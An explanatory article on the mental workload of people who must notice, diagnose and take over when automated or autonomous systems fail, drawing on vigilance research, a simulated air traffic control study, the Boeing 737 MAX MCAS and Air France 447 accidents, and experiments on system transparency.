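# The Load on People Who Must Take Over When Autonomous Systems Fail

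## What a person must do when an autonomous system fails

Automatic systems fly aircraft, control the temperature of chemical plants, keep cars in lane and give patients measured doses of drugs. They all sometimes make errors or encounter situations their designers did not foresee, and a person usually has to step in. Intervention covers everything from noticing the error to restoring normal work, and takeover is the step in which the person resumes manual control. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined both for more than forty years, mostly in cockpits, control rooms, cars and military teams.

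The person who has to intervene is often in a poor position to do so. They may have lost track of events while the system was running smoothly, be unable to tell what the system was doing, or be busy with other work.

### The steps of an intervention

An invented example shows what the job involves. A nurse in an intensive care unit looks after two patients. One of them depends on a drug that holds up his blood pressure, and an automated infusion pump reads the pressure and adjusts the flow. While the nurse is busy with the other patient, the pump stops in mid-dose. She now has five things to do:

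1. Notice. She hears an alarm, or sees the pressure falling on a monitor, or for a while does neither.
2. Diagnose. The line may have a kink, the battery may be flat, or the software may have cut the flow after a false pressure reading.
3. Decide whether to take control. She can restart the pump, replace it, set the flow by hand, or leave the drug off if the pressure turns out to be safe without it.
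4. Act. She connects a simpler pump and chooses the rate herself, which she has not had to do all week.
5. Restore the team's work. She tells the doctor, works out how much of the dose went in, finds someone to finish with the other patient and takes the faulty pump out of use.

These steps are listed in order for convenience, but people return to earlier ones. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, described a case from space shuttle mission control in which a controller noticed, several minutes into the ascent, an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit. The cause was a leak, not an error by an autonomous system, but the controllers' work was similar. They recognised the leak at once, and a quick calculation put its rate below the limit for aborting the ascent. They then changed the order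 in which the power units would shut down, partly because the new order would give them more information to diagnose the leak.

### Automation, autonomy and opacity

An automated system carries out set functions, while an autonomous system chooses among courses of action with some independence. The pump in the example adjusts its flow by a fixed rule, so it is automated, however complex the rule. A system that selected the drug as well as the dose, and changed its methods with experience, would have some autonomy.

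The distinction between automation and autonomy is not clear-cut. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) distinguish autonomy by its self-governance, adaptability and learning. In their account, automation is of no use outside the context its designers programmed, while autonomy can respond to situations beyond it. Yet they also hold that all machines are deterministic and algorithmic, which puts the distinction "in the eye of the human beholder". Usage varies even within single documents. In the glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US study of people working alongside AI, the entry for autonomy requires the ability to respond to situations the designers did not anticipate, but the entry for automation treats "fully automated" and "autonomous" as the same thing.

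When automation departs from its set function, that is an error, and anyone who knows the function can in principle spot it. An autonomous system's surprising action may instead be better than the expected one, so the person intervening has to judge whether it is a mistake.

That judgement is hardest when the system is opaque, meaning that a person cannot readily tell its state, its reasons or its next action. The remedy is transparency, which means the system shows what it is doing, why, what it expects to happen and how sure it is. But Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, warns that indiscriminate disclosure can add to a pilot's workload. Opacity depends as much on the reader and the time available as on the machine. The pump may keep a log that records exactly why it stopped, but the log is no help to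 a nurse who has one minute and has never opened it.

### Situation awareness and mental workload

Two further ideas describe the person's state. The first is situation awareness. The standard model, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The nurse reaches level 1 when she sees the falling pressure and the stationary pump, level 2 when she connects them, and level 3 when she realises how few minutes remain before the pressure becomes dangerous. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) named attention and working memory (the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about) as critical limits on acquiring situation awareness.

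The levels can fail separately. In his NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) traced poor responses to automation failures partly to people not noticing that something was wrong (a loss at level 1) and partly to their not understanding what was wrong (a loss at level 2). People who have been watching a system instead of doing the task are especially prone to both. They are "out of the loop", which the National Academies define as being slower to detect a problem and, after detecting it, slower to understand it.

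Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and memory, relative to what the person has available. Specialists have never settled on a definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected 68 and found none that the field as a whole accepts, although the relation between demand and capacity recurs throughout. One version in their collection suits interventions particularly well because it follows the load from moment to moment:

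workload at a given moment = mental resources required ÷ mental resources available

When the fraction is above 1, the person is overloaded, a case that many of the 68 definitions leave out. Load can rise in two ways. The demand on the nurse goes up when the pump stops, and she may also have less capacity to meet it because she is tired or out of practice. Longo and colleagues describe a theory that attentional capacity itself varies with the demands of the task. Its proponents use it to explain why people perform badly when they have too little to do. If the theory is right, a long quiet spell leaves a supervisor with less attentional capacity at the moment of failure.

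### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of why people are left having to take over from automated systems. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers who see human operators as unreliable and inefficient try to remove them by automating every task they can. The operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that few designers think to support. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

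Automation removes the practice that those tasks need. Bainbridge pointed to studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made very few actions and the process moved smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced operator. An operator who sets the process swinging after taking over will struggle to tell whether the readings reflect a fault in the plant or the operator's own corrections. Takeovers usually happen because something is already wrong, which is when the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average.

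Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. They learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching does not replace this experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

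She also thought that designers give the human monitor an impossible task when they install a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the decision. The monitor then has no sound basis for knowing which of the computer's decisions to accept. An autonomous system makes this harder because its choices do not follow a fixed rule that the monitor could learn.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of industry, and her claim about later generations was a forecast. She also set limits on the argument. A process that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within a few seconds, a person cannot help, so the automatic response must be reliable. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in their normal work. The argument applies to processes that seldom fail but that somebody must stabilise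 over minutes when they do, such as an aircraft in flight. For these processes, it has lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist, and the National Academies list them among the findings that may bear on teams of people and AI.

### Why the load jumps

Bainbridge's argument mostly concerns the person's capacity, but the demands on that person also change. The supervisor's load usually falls while the system works and jumps when it fails, often within moments. Woods and Patterson explain that trouble in one part of a process spreads to others, and that more trouble takes more monitoring, knowledge and communication to deal with. Dealing with the automation also takes work, which tends to be needed at the same time. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener coined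 the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that helps when people have little to do and adds work when they are busiest.

Average workload hides how much a person must do at once when an automated system fails. Suppose an automated pump saves a nurse three minutes an hour for a hundred hours, then fails and takes twenty minutes of her time. She is 280 minutes better off overall, but the twenty minutes come all at once, while a patient's blood pressure is dropping, and the time she saved earlier doesn't help her then.

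Automation does not reliably reduce load during normal running. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aiding made overall performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Where automation does free up time, organisations tend to fill it. Automation is often meant to let people do other things, so they are likely to be doing those things when it fails, which the National Academies call the multitasking effect. How much the load rises at failure depends partly on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the system had been doing.

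However, Bainbridge also reports a study in which pilots facing an emergency in the aircraft itself said they planned more deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them from flying by hand. Automation that keeps working when something else fails can therefore reduce the load on a person. The jump in load occurs when the system that fails is the one that was doing the work.

The National Research Council's *Workload Transition* (1993) covers people who face abrupt changes in workload, including air traffic controllers, emergency-room staff and long-distance drivers. It cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez as examples of teams that failed to respond appropriately. It reports that case histories suggest performance is sometimes dangerously degraded after a sudden change, but in *Recommendations for Research* it describes the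 research base as sparse. Accidents show that such failures happen but not how often, because crews that cope leave fewer reports.

### Four sources of load

The jump has four sources, and they call for different remedies.

A person who takes over from a failed system must catch up on the situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions about the process, which were more useful than the raw readings. An operator who must act in the first minute of a failure has had no time to do this and has to decide with minimal information.

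The person must also work out what the system is doing. Even simple equipment can be hard to read. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can counteract a developing fault so steadily that no trend becomes apparent until the fault is beyond control. Explanations from the machine may not help. Woods and Patterson describe diagnostic expert systems (early AI programs) that explained their conclusions only after reaching them, in a form unconnected to the other displays. During a crisis, operators had to stop and fit the explanation to everything else they were watching, and many ignored it.

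The person must also do the task itself, with whatever skill they still have. It is rarely the normal task, because a fault calls for unusual actions, and each misjudged action needs another to correct it.

Finally, the person must coordinate with others. In the shuttle case, the mechanical systems controllers told the flight director about the leak, and the team passed the changed plan to the astronauts. Controllers of other affected subsystems and the engineers who had designed the power units then asked for details, and a series of meetings followed on how the leak would affect re-entry and a planned docking with the Mir space station. Shared voice channels saved the controllers some of this work, because colleagues could overhear an update without anyone having to repeat it. Software engineers who repair failed online services face the same burden. Incoming helpers need a briefing, and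 must understand the tasks they have taken on, before their skills are useful, according to a 2019 article in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers.

A remedy for one source of load can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A clearer display on the pump would help the nurse understand it, but she would still be out of practice at judging the right dose. A second nurse could take over the other patient, but the first nurse would have to explain what that patient needs while working on the pump, because only she knows.

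## Noticing that the system has gone wrong

People who supervise automation often notice problems late, which delays their intervention. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency with automation, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in a US aviation safety database. The most common lapse in situation awareness was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972. Its crew were dealing with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was losing height.

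### Drifting attention and reliable systems

Attention drifts when a person watches for rare events. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory work on this in 1948, and found that people missed more signals after the first half hour of a watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, reproduces results from three laboratories where people looked for about thirty signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, they fell from about 70% to just over 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. People also respond more slowly to the signals they catch.

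Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from the background) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). Lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion would each reduce detections, and early experiments that tried to tell them apart reached opposite conclusions. People may also stop attending to the display because they look away or think about something else. The review treats this as critically important, partly because it is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The difference matters to designers because a clearer signal helps someone who is looking and cannot make it out, but does little for someone who is thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*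 describes the shift to unrelated thoughts as unconscious, so that person may not know their attention has shifted.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive, as an organisation might after a missed failure, had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

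The US aviation database defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. Unlike the vigilance decline, which grows with time on watch, complacency comes from the system's record and can be present from the first minute. If a system fails once in a thousand hours and its supervisor looks at it every minute, the supervisor will look about 60,000 times for each failure. A supervisor with other work to do therefore has good reason to look elsewhere, although the word "complacency" suggests a fault of character.

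People may not resume checking a system when its reliability changes. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which one third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout the period when it was failing. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy people may stop tracking a system's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it. This is a conjecture about busier workplaces, because the study's participants had only one task. If it is right, people will be slowest to notice that a system has deteriorated when they have the most other work.

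### Failures with and without an alarm

Some failures set off an alarm. A nurse's infusion pump requires almost nothing of her until it stops and the alarm sounds. The alarm draws her away from another patient at a moment she did not choose, and she has to find out what it means.

Now suppose the pump keeps running but delivers too little of the drug, and no alarm sounds. The nurse has to detect this silent failure herself from the patient's falling blood pressure. This takes attention throughout her shift, because she has to keep checking a pump that is nearly always working.

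Silent failures are especially hard to notice when the system does not act. A wrong action usually has a visible effect, such as an aircraft turning the wrong way. But when conflict-detection software misses two aircraft on course to pass too close together, they look the same on the screen as a pair it was right not to flag. Only a person who works out the flight paths independently can tell the difference, and the software was meant to save that work. A silent problem may also occur without a fault. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) cites aviation events in which the automation worked as designed but the crew did not have an adequate picture of its state or behaviour.

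*Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) measured how long drivers took to respond to a silent failure of level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off it after 8.5 seconds. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 130 metres in the extra 4.8 seconds. Hands-off drivers spent some of that time reaching for the wheel, so the gap is not all a delay in noticing.

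Supervising an automated car does not reliably leave the driver with spare attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*. Some studies report lower workload with level 2 automation than with manual driving, and others find no change.

### An experiment in simulated air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied how 204 students at the University of Western Australia, with an average age of 21, responded when automation failed to act. Each student controlled a simulated sector of airspace that typically held eight aircraft. They accepted incoming aircraft, handed off outgoing ones, and looked for conflicts, meaning pairs that would come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other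 without intervention.

Half the students had automation that resolved conflicts by instructing one of the two aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. The other half had automation that only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs were near misses that needed no action, so the students had to judge which ones would come too close and resolve those conflicts themselves.

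After training and half an hour of practice without automation, each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts in all. The automation handled 24 correctly, a reliability of 80%, and missed six. When it missed a conflict, the display still showed the automation as active, and an alert sounded only after the aircraft had already come too close.

Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task, each from 1 to 10. The failures came about three minutes after a pause. For each failure, the researchers averaged the student's ratings from the two preceding pauses and compared the result with the student's average for the whole experiment. This let them test whether a student did worse when more tired than usual, as well as whether tired students did worse than others.

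The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of conflicts they resolved after the automation missed them (p = .14). But the students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the missed ones than the students whose automation only highlighted them (d = 0.46). An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed shown in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum horizontal separation. Students with highlighting had to judge converging pairs throughout, which probably helped them spot an unmarked one. They also made more false alarms (d = 0.63), intervening between aircraft that would have passed safely. The response time includes noticing, judging and acting, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 12.1 seconds was delay in noticing.

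The ratings predicted whether students resolved a missed conflict. The table gives the change in the odds of resolving it when a student's rating was one point above their own average.

| Rating one point above the student's own average | All students | Automation resolved conflicts | Automation highlighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times lower | 1.51 times lower | 2.02 times lower |
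| Fatigue | 1.40 times lower | no significant effect | 1.71 times lower |
| Trust in the automation | 1.36 times higher | no significant effect | 1.54 times higher |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so these figures overstate the change in the chance. If, for illustration, a student would normally resolve 80% of missed conflicts, the odds are 4 to 1. One extra point of workload would lower them to about 2.3 to 1, or a 70% chance. From the same 80%, an extra point of fatigue would lower the chance to about 74%, and an extra point of trust would raise it to about 84%.

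Students who were on average more tired than the others also did worse, with odds 1.13 times lower for each extra point of tiredness. None of the ratings predicted response time across all the students, but in the group with highlighting, each extra point of workload went with a response 5.76 seconds slower.

The figures for all students are safer to use than those for the two groups separately. In the table, fatigue and trust appear to matter only when automation does less, but when Griffiths and colleagues let the effects of the ratings differ between the groups, their model fitted the data no better than a simpler one that assumed the same effects for both.

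The workload result is at odds with the theory that attentional capacity shrinks when people have too little to do. Even students whose automation resolved conflicts missed more when they felt busier than usual. This does not rule out harm from long quiet spells, since the students always had aircraft to accept and hand off.

### The result on trust

Griffiths and colleagues found that students resolved more of the conflicts the system missed when their trust in it was above their own average. Complacency would have the opposite effect, because a person who trusts a system more than usual would check it less and miss more of its failures.

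The same group's earlier study, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), had suggested the opposite. It tested 102 students, using only the automation that resolved conflicts. Students responded more slowly to the next failure when their trust rose above their own average, unless their trust was low compared with other students'. Among students with high trust, each extra point of trust was associated with a delay of 9.79 seconds. Workload had no effect. Fatigue seemed to help students who were less tired than most, as they responded faster when it rose.

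The earlier result on trust was about speed, and the later one was about whether students resolved the conflict at all. This difference does not fully reconcile them, because the 2025 experiment repeated the earlier condition with another 102 students and found no effect of trust on either measure. Average performance was equivalent in the two studies, but the later students reported more fatigue and workload, which may explain some of the differences.

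Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust can mean a person has become better at predicting what the automation will do. A student who has learned which pairs the software highlights is better able to notice one it has missed. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and had tentatively predicted that the earlier pattern would recur. A simpler explanation is that students who were coping well with the traffic may have trusted the automation more and also had attention to spare for its mistakes. Each rating was analysed in a separate model, so the result on trust does not account for workload or fatigue.

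On this evidence, a supervisor should not treat a rise in a worker's trust as a warning or a reassurance. The findings on workload and fatigue fit better with what is known about limited attention, but they too differ from the earlier study and need to be replicated.

### What students and frequent failures limit

The automation in the experiment failed on one conflict in five, or about once every fifteen minutes. Few organisations would put such a system into service. When failures are that frequent, people expect more of them. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common, and also made more false reports. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, by Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), 54 people moved boxes with a virtual robot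 in a computer game, and those whose robot failed trusted it less. So the students in the air traffic experiment were probably more watchful, at least after the first failure, than a controller whose system has worked for months.

The pauses every three minutes to answer questions may also have kept participants watchful, since similar short interruptions reduced the vigilance decline in Jenkins's experiment. Both features suggest that the study understates how often people miss rare failures during long, unbroken watches.

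The effect of using students is harder to judge. Trained controllers are better at spotting conflicts, and according to *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a working automated system, operators who are more confident in themselves than in the automation are more likely to do a task by hand. Controllers might therefore check more than students do. But they also have far more experience of systems that work, which might lead them to check less. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial processes, report that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance over twenty years of realistic simulator experiments. Their finding is a reason not to apply the 12.1 seconds to a real control room.

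When a conflict is missed, real airspace also has more safeguards than the simulation, which relied on the student alone. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, lists computerised conflict alerts on the ground, collision-avoidance equipment in the aircraft, and pilots looking out of the window.

### Choices for the person in charge

The person responsible for an automated system can add alarms, schedule checks or keep part of the task manual. Each requires attention at a different time.

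An alarm suits failures that the designers foresaw and a sensor can detect. It works best when it monitors the outcome as well as the machine. An alarm on the patient's blood pressure will catch any pump fault that lets the pressure fall, even one the pump's software cannot detect, but only after the fall has begun. Setting the alarm to sound earlier gives the nurse more time but produces more false alarms.

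False alarms can easily outnumber real ones when failures are rare. If a system fails once in a thousand hours and its alarm sounds wrongly once in twenty hours, people will hear fifty false alarms for each real one. Each one interrupts their work, and they will learn that the alarm is usually wrong. One way to reduce the interruptions is to give alerts in two stages. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes an airborne collision-avoidance system that shows nearby traffic on a display and adds a sound only if a collision may be imminent. Pilots can check the weaker evidence at a glance, and the sound interrupts them only when the evidence is stronger.

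Scheduled checks can find failures that no alarm covers. The person has to check the process itself, since a status light may still show the system as active, as it did in the air traffic simulation. A 15-second check every five minutes takes three minutes an hour, and a failure will go unnoticed for two and a half minutes on average and five at worst. That is reasonable if the process changes slowly. If somebody must notice within 30 seconds, the checks will take half their time, and an alarm or an automatic shutdown makes more sense. Checks are also easy to skip under pressure, so they should be assigned to somebody who has time to do them.

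Keeping part of the task manual gives people a reason to look at the process. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared two ways of automating target selection and attack while pilots also tracked and monitored by hand. In one, the computer handled the target from selection to weapon release. In the other, it located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the release. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they controlled the release.

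This also means more work while the system is running well, and in the air traffic study it meant more false alarms too. The students missed more failures when their workload was above its usual level, so a manual step helps only if the person has the capacity for it. With highlighting, anyone who comes to look only at the highlighted pairs will miss a pair the software left out. The amount of automation also affects the takeover itself, and a later section covers the wider evidence.

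Griffiths and colleagues suggest using signs of workload and fatigue to adjust the work before a failure happens. Giving an overloaded person more automation could slow them down, since the students in the study took 12.1 seconds longer under that arrangement. Johnson, reviewing research on systems that reallocate tasks automatically, notes that reallocation triggered by a person's performance sometimes increased their workload and fatigue. It may be better to reduce the amount of work. Trampitsch-Vink, in *Automate to illuminate*, describes how Austro Control, the Austrian air traffic service, uses live data to calculate performance and fatigue risks, and bases decisions about staffing and airspace sectors on them. This relieves controllers without leaving them further out of the loop, provided other controllers are available.

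## Working out what the system is doing

After noticing a failure, a person has to find its cause, because different causes need different responses. This takes longer when the system doesn't show what it is doing. If an infusion pump stops and the nurse cannot see why, she has to work out from what she can observe which operating mode it was in, what dose it was aiming for and why it stopped.

This reasoning uses the same limited working memory that she needs for the patient. She has to remember which explanations are still possible and what each one predicts, while the evidence changes. A further drop in blood pressure could come from the missing drug or from internal bleeding. If she restarts the pump and the pressure rises, she still does not know whether the software will stop it again. A correct message such as "stopped: pressure reading implausible" would save her most of this work.

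### Mode confusion

Many automatic systems have several modes, and the same display can mean different things in each. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode but it is in another. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) say it is common with autopilots and flight management systems, the computers that guide an aircraft along its planned route. These systems have many modes, the conditions for switching between them are complicated, and the computer often makes the switch itself. Pilots may also be unable to see the inputs that trigger a switch.

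MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows how hidden inputs mislead people. Boeing added it to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The original software acted when a sensor read a high angle of attack, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as those conditions lasted.

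In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the sensor gave a falsely high reading from the start of the flight. The software did not push the nose down until the autopilot was off and the flaps were in, so the nose dropped after ordinary steps in a climb, well after the fault began. The pilots' instruments did not show the sensor's reading. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person who could see it would have suspected the sensor, because an aircraft that is accelerating and climbing normally is not stalling. The same fault had set off many other alarms, which the pilots were already trying to explain.

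Boeing's revised software also requires that the two angle-of-attack sensors agree and that the software has not already acted in the same event. These conditions make a false activation less likely, but a pilot who wonders why the software has or has not acted must now consider five conditions.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders, recovered from the seabed in 2011.

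The captain had left the cockpit to rest. The co-pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the one monitoring had 6,547. At 02:10:05, while they were cruising at 35,000 feet, the speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight control computers also switched to "alternate law", a fallback mode in which they no longer protect the aircraft against a stall.

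The flying pilot took over by hand and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot said that they had lost the speeds. He began reading out the messages on the central warning screen, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. A stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the disconnection. The flying pilot kept making nose-up inputs. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then fell. When the captain came back, a little over a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 02:14:28.

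The most important information missing from the cockpit was the cause of the problem. The flight control computers' check for several blocked probes had triggered, but the warning screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. No message showed that the computers had rejected the speed readings. New messages quickly displaced earlier ones, and the screen displayed a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have led the crew to think the main danger was flying too fast.

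The crew also had little to show them how close they were to a stall. The strip that marks the stall speed on the speed scale disappears when the computers cannot calculate that speed, and no other visual display specifically indicates an approaching stall. Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his control stick.

The stall warning was misleading too. As the captain returned, the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. About half a minute later the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again, and the warning came back.

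The crew had other information but misread or dismissed it. The stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. They may not have registered it, because a different alarm had been sounding for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds. They may also have heard it and thought it false. The stall warning had already sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, and in similar incidents that BEA studied, almost all the crews who heard it considered it irrelevant.

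The flying pilot seems to have been unsure whether the aircraft was stalling or flying too fast, two dangers that call for opposite responses. When the warning began, he applied full thrust, as a pilot might in a stall. Fifty-one seconds later he said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the thrust to idle, as a pilot might when flying too fast. An aircraft shakes as it stalls, and he may have taken the shaking for a sign of high speed.

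Mode confusion probably contributed. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and later came back automatically. Before the failure it had guided the pilots to hold their altitude, but it returned in a different mode that guided them to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The display showed the new mode, but neither pilot called it out. BEA thinks the flying pilot probably tried to follow the crossbars and may have believed they were keeping him at cruising level.

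The monitoring pilot switched the flying pilot's instruments to another source of speed data, apparently to give him a valid reading. The original source was about to recover, so the switch kept a false speed on the display for longer. The captain then arrived, having seen none of this. To diagnose the problem, he would have had to ask two frightened colleagues what had happened and in what order, and there was no time.

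It is unclear how much opacity contributed to the accident. The pilots' reasons can only be inferred from their recorded voices and the flight data, and the recorders did not store the speed shown on the flying pilot's side. The instruments still showed the climb, which is how the monitoring pilot noticed it. Crews in the earlier incidents also lost their speed readings and doubted the stall warning, but did not crash. The flying pilot, who had no practice in flying by hand at high altitude, pulled up sharply and turned a brief loss of readings into an emergency.

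A message naming the cause would still have helped by pointing the crew to the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots to switch off the flight director. Both co-pilots had practised that procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise involved no warning messages, and the real failure produced many.

### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the most widely used model of transparency in 2014. It follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and sorts the information a system can show by the kind of understanding it supports. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes a display based on this model for an autonomous machine that accompanies a squad of soldiers. At level 1 the display showed the machine's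 current resources, at level 2 its priorities as it followed the squad, and at level 3 how its actions would affect its future resources. It also showed how uncertain the information was.

The table applies the levels to the pump and to the Air France flight, which took place before the model existed.

| Level | What the system shows | Infusion pump | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing | "Stopped" | Shown: autopilot off, alternate law |
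| 2 | Why | "Pressure reading implausible" | Missing: the computers had rejected the speed readings |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | "Pressure may reach the danger limit in about four minutes" | Missing: how close the aircraft was to a stall |

The model is a way of sorting information, and designers must still decide how much a person can take in. Researchers have also placed the same kind of information at different levels of the model, which makes their results harder to compare.

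### What the experiments on transparency found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. They narrowed 1,714 records to 17 studies. The oldest was from 2014, and more than half were military.

Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Two found that it improved overall with more transparency. Another found better comprehension and projection (levels 2 and 3) but did not report an overall result, and two had mixed results. The other four found no effect.

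Mental workload rose in only two studies, fell in four, and did not change in the others that reported it. In one of the two studies where it rose, people's eyes rested longer on a display with more symbols, and in the other they had more text to read.

The results on performance depended on the task. When a system proposed a plan and a person accepted or rejected it, three studies found that people made better choices with more transparency, and none found worse ones. Decision time rose in one study, fell in two and stayed the same in another. When people only watched the system, there was little sign of any effect.

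Five studies come closest to an intervention, because people supervised the system and stepped in when necessary. Most of the benefits in awareness, workload and speed of response appeared in this group, but Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators show how easily they disappear. In the first two experiments, the operators saw what the automation was doing displayed next to the components it controlled, or heard spoken messages about it. Their workload fell, and they responded faster and detected more problems. In the second experiment, they also reported better awareness when the messages covered what had failed and why than when the messages covered only what had failed or there were no messages. The Air France crew lacked this kind of information.

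In the third experiment an automated agent started up the whole plant, and extra screens showed its activities. The operators' awareness and workload did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant itself. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

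The review supports transparency as a default, with some reservations. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the work, often students, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Different ways of measuring awareness can also give different results. In one study, awareness improved on a test that questioned people about the situation, but not on a questionnaire in which they rated their own awareness. In six studies people never had to step in, so those studies provide little evidence about finding a fault under pressure.

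### Does more information mean more load?

The evidence is mixed on whether systems that show people more information also increase their workload. Reading takes attention, and on the Air France flight the monitoring pilot spent several seconds reading out messages that did not help him while the aircraft was climbing away from safe flight. In the review, however, workload rose in only two studies. Findings from the wider research on AI systems that explain their outputs are also inconsistent. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites some studies in which explanations lowered workload, others in which they raised it, and others in which they made little difference.

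The disagreement is easier to understand if the amount of information is separated from its usefulness. Sanneman and colleagues do this with a formula from information theory. They look for explanations that maximise

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

X is everything the system takes into account, Z is the explanation, and Y is the value the system assigns to a situation. The first term measures how much information the explanation gives a person about that value. The second measures the explanation's complexity, meaning how much detail about X it contains. Both are in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A higher β penalises detail more, so it favours simpler explanations.

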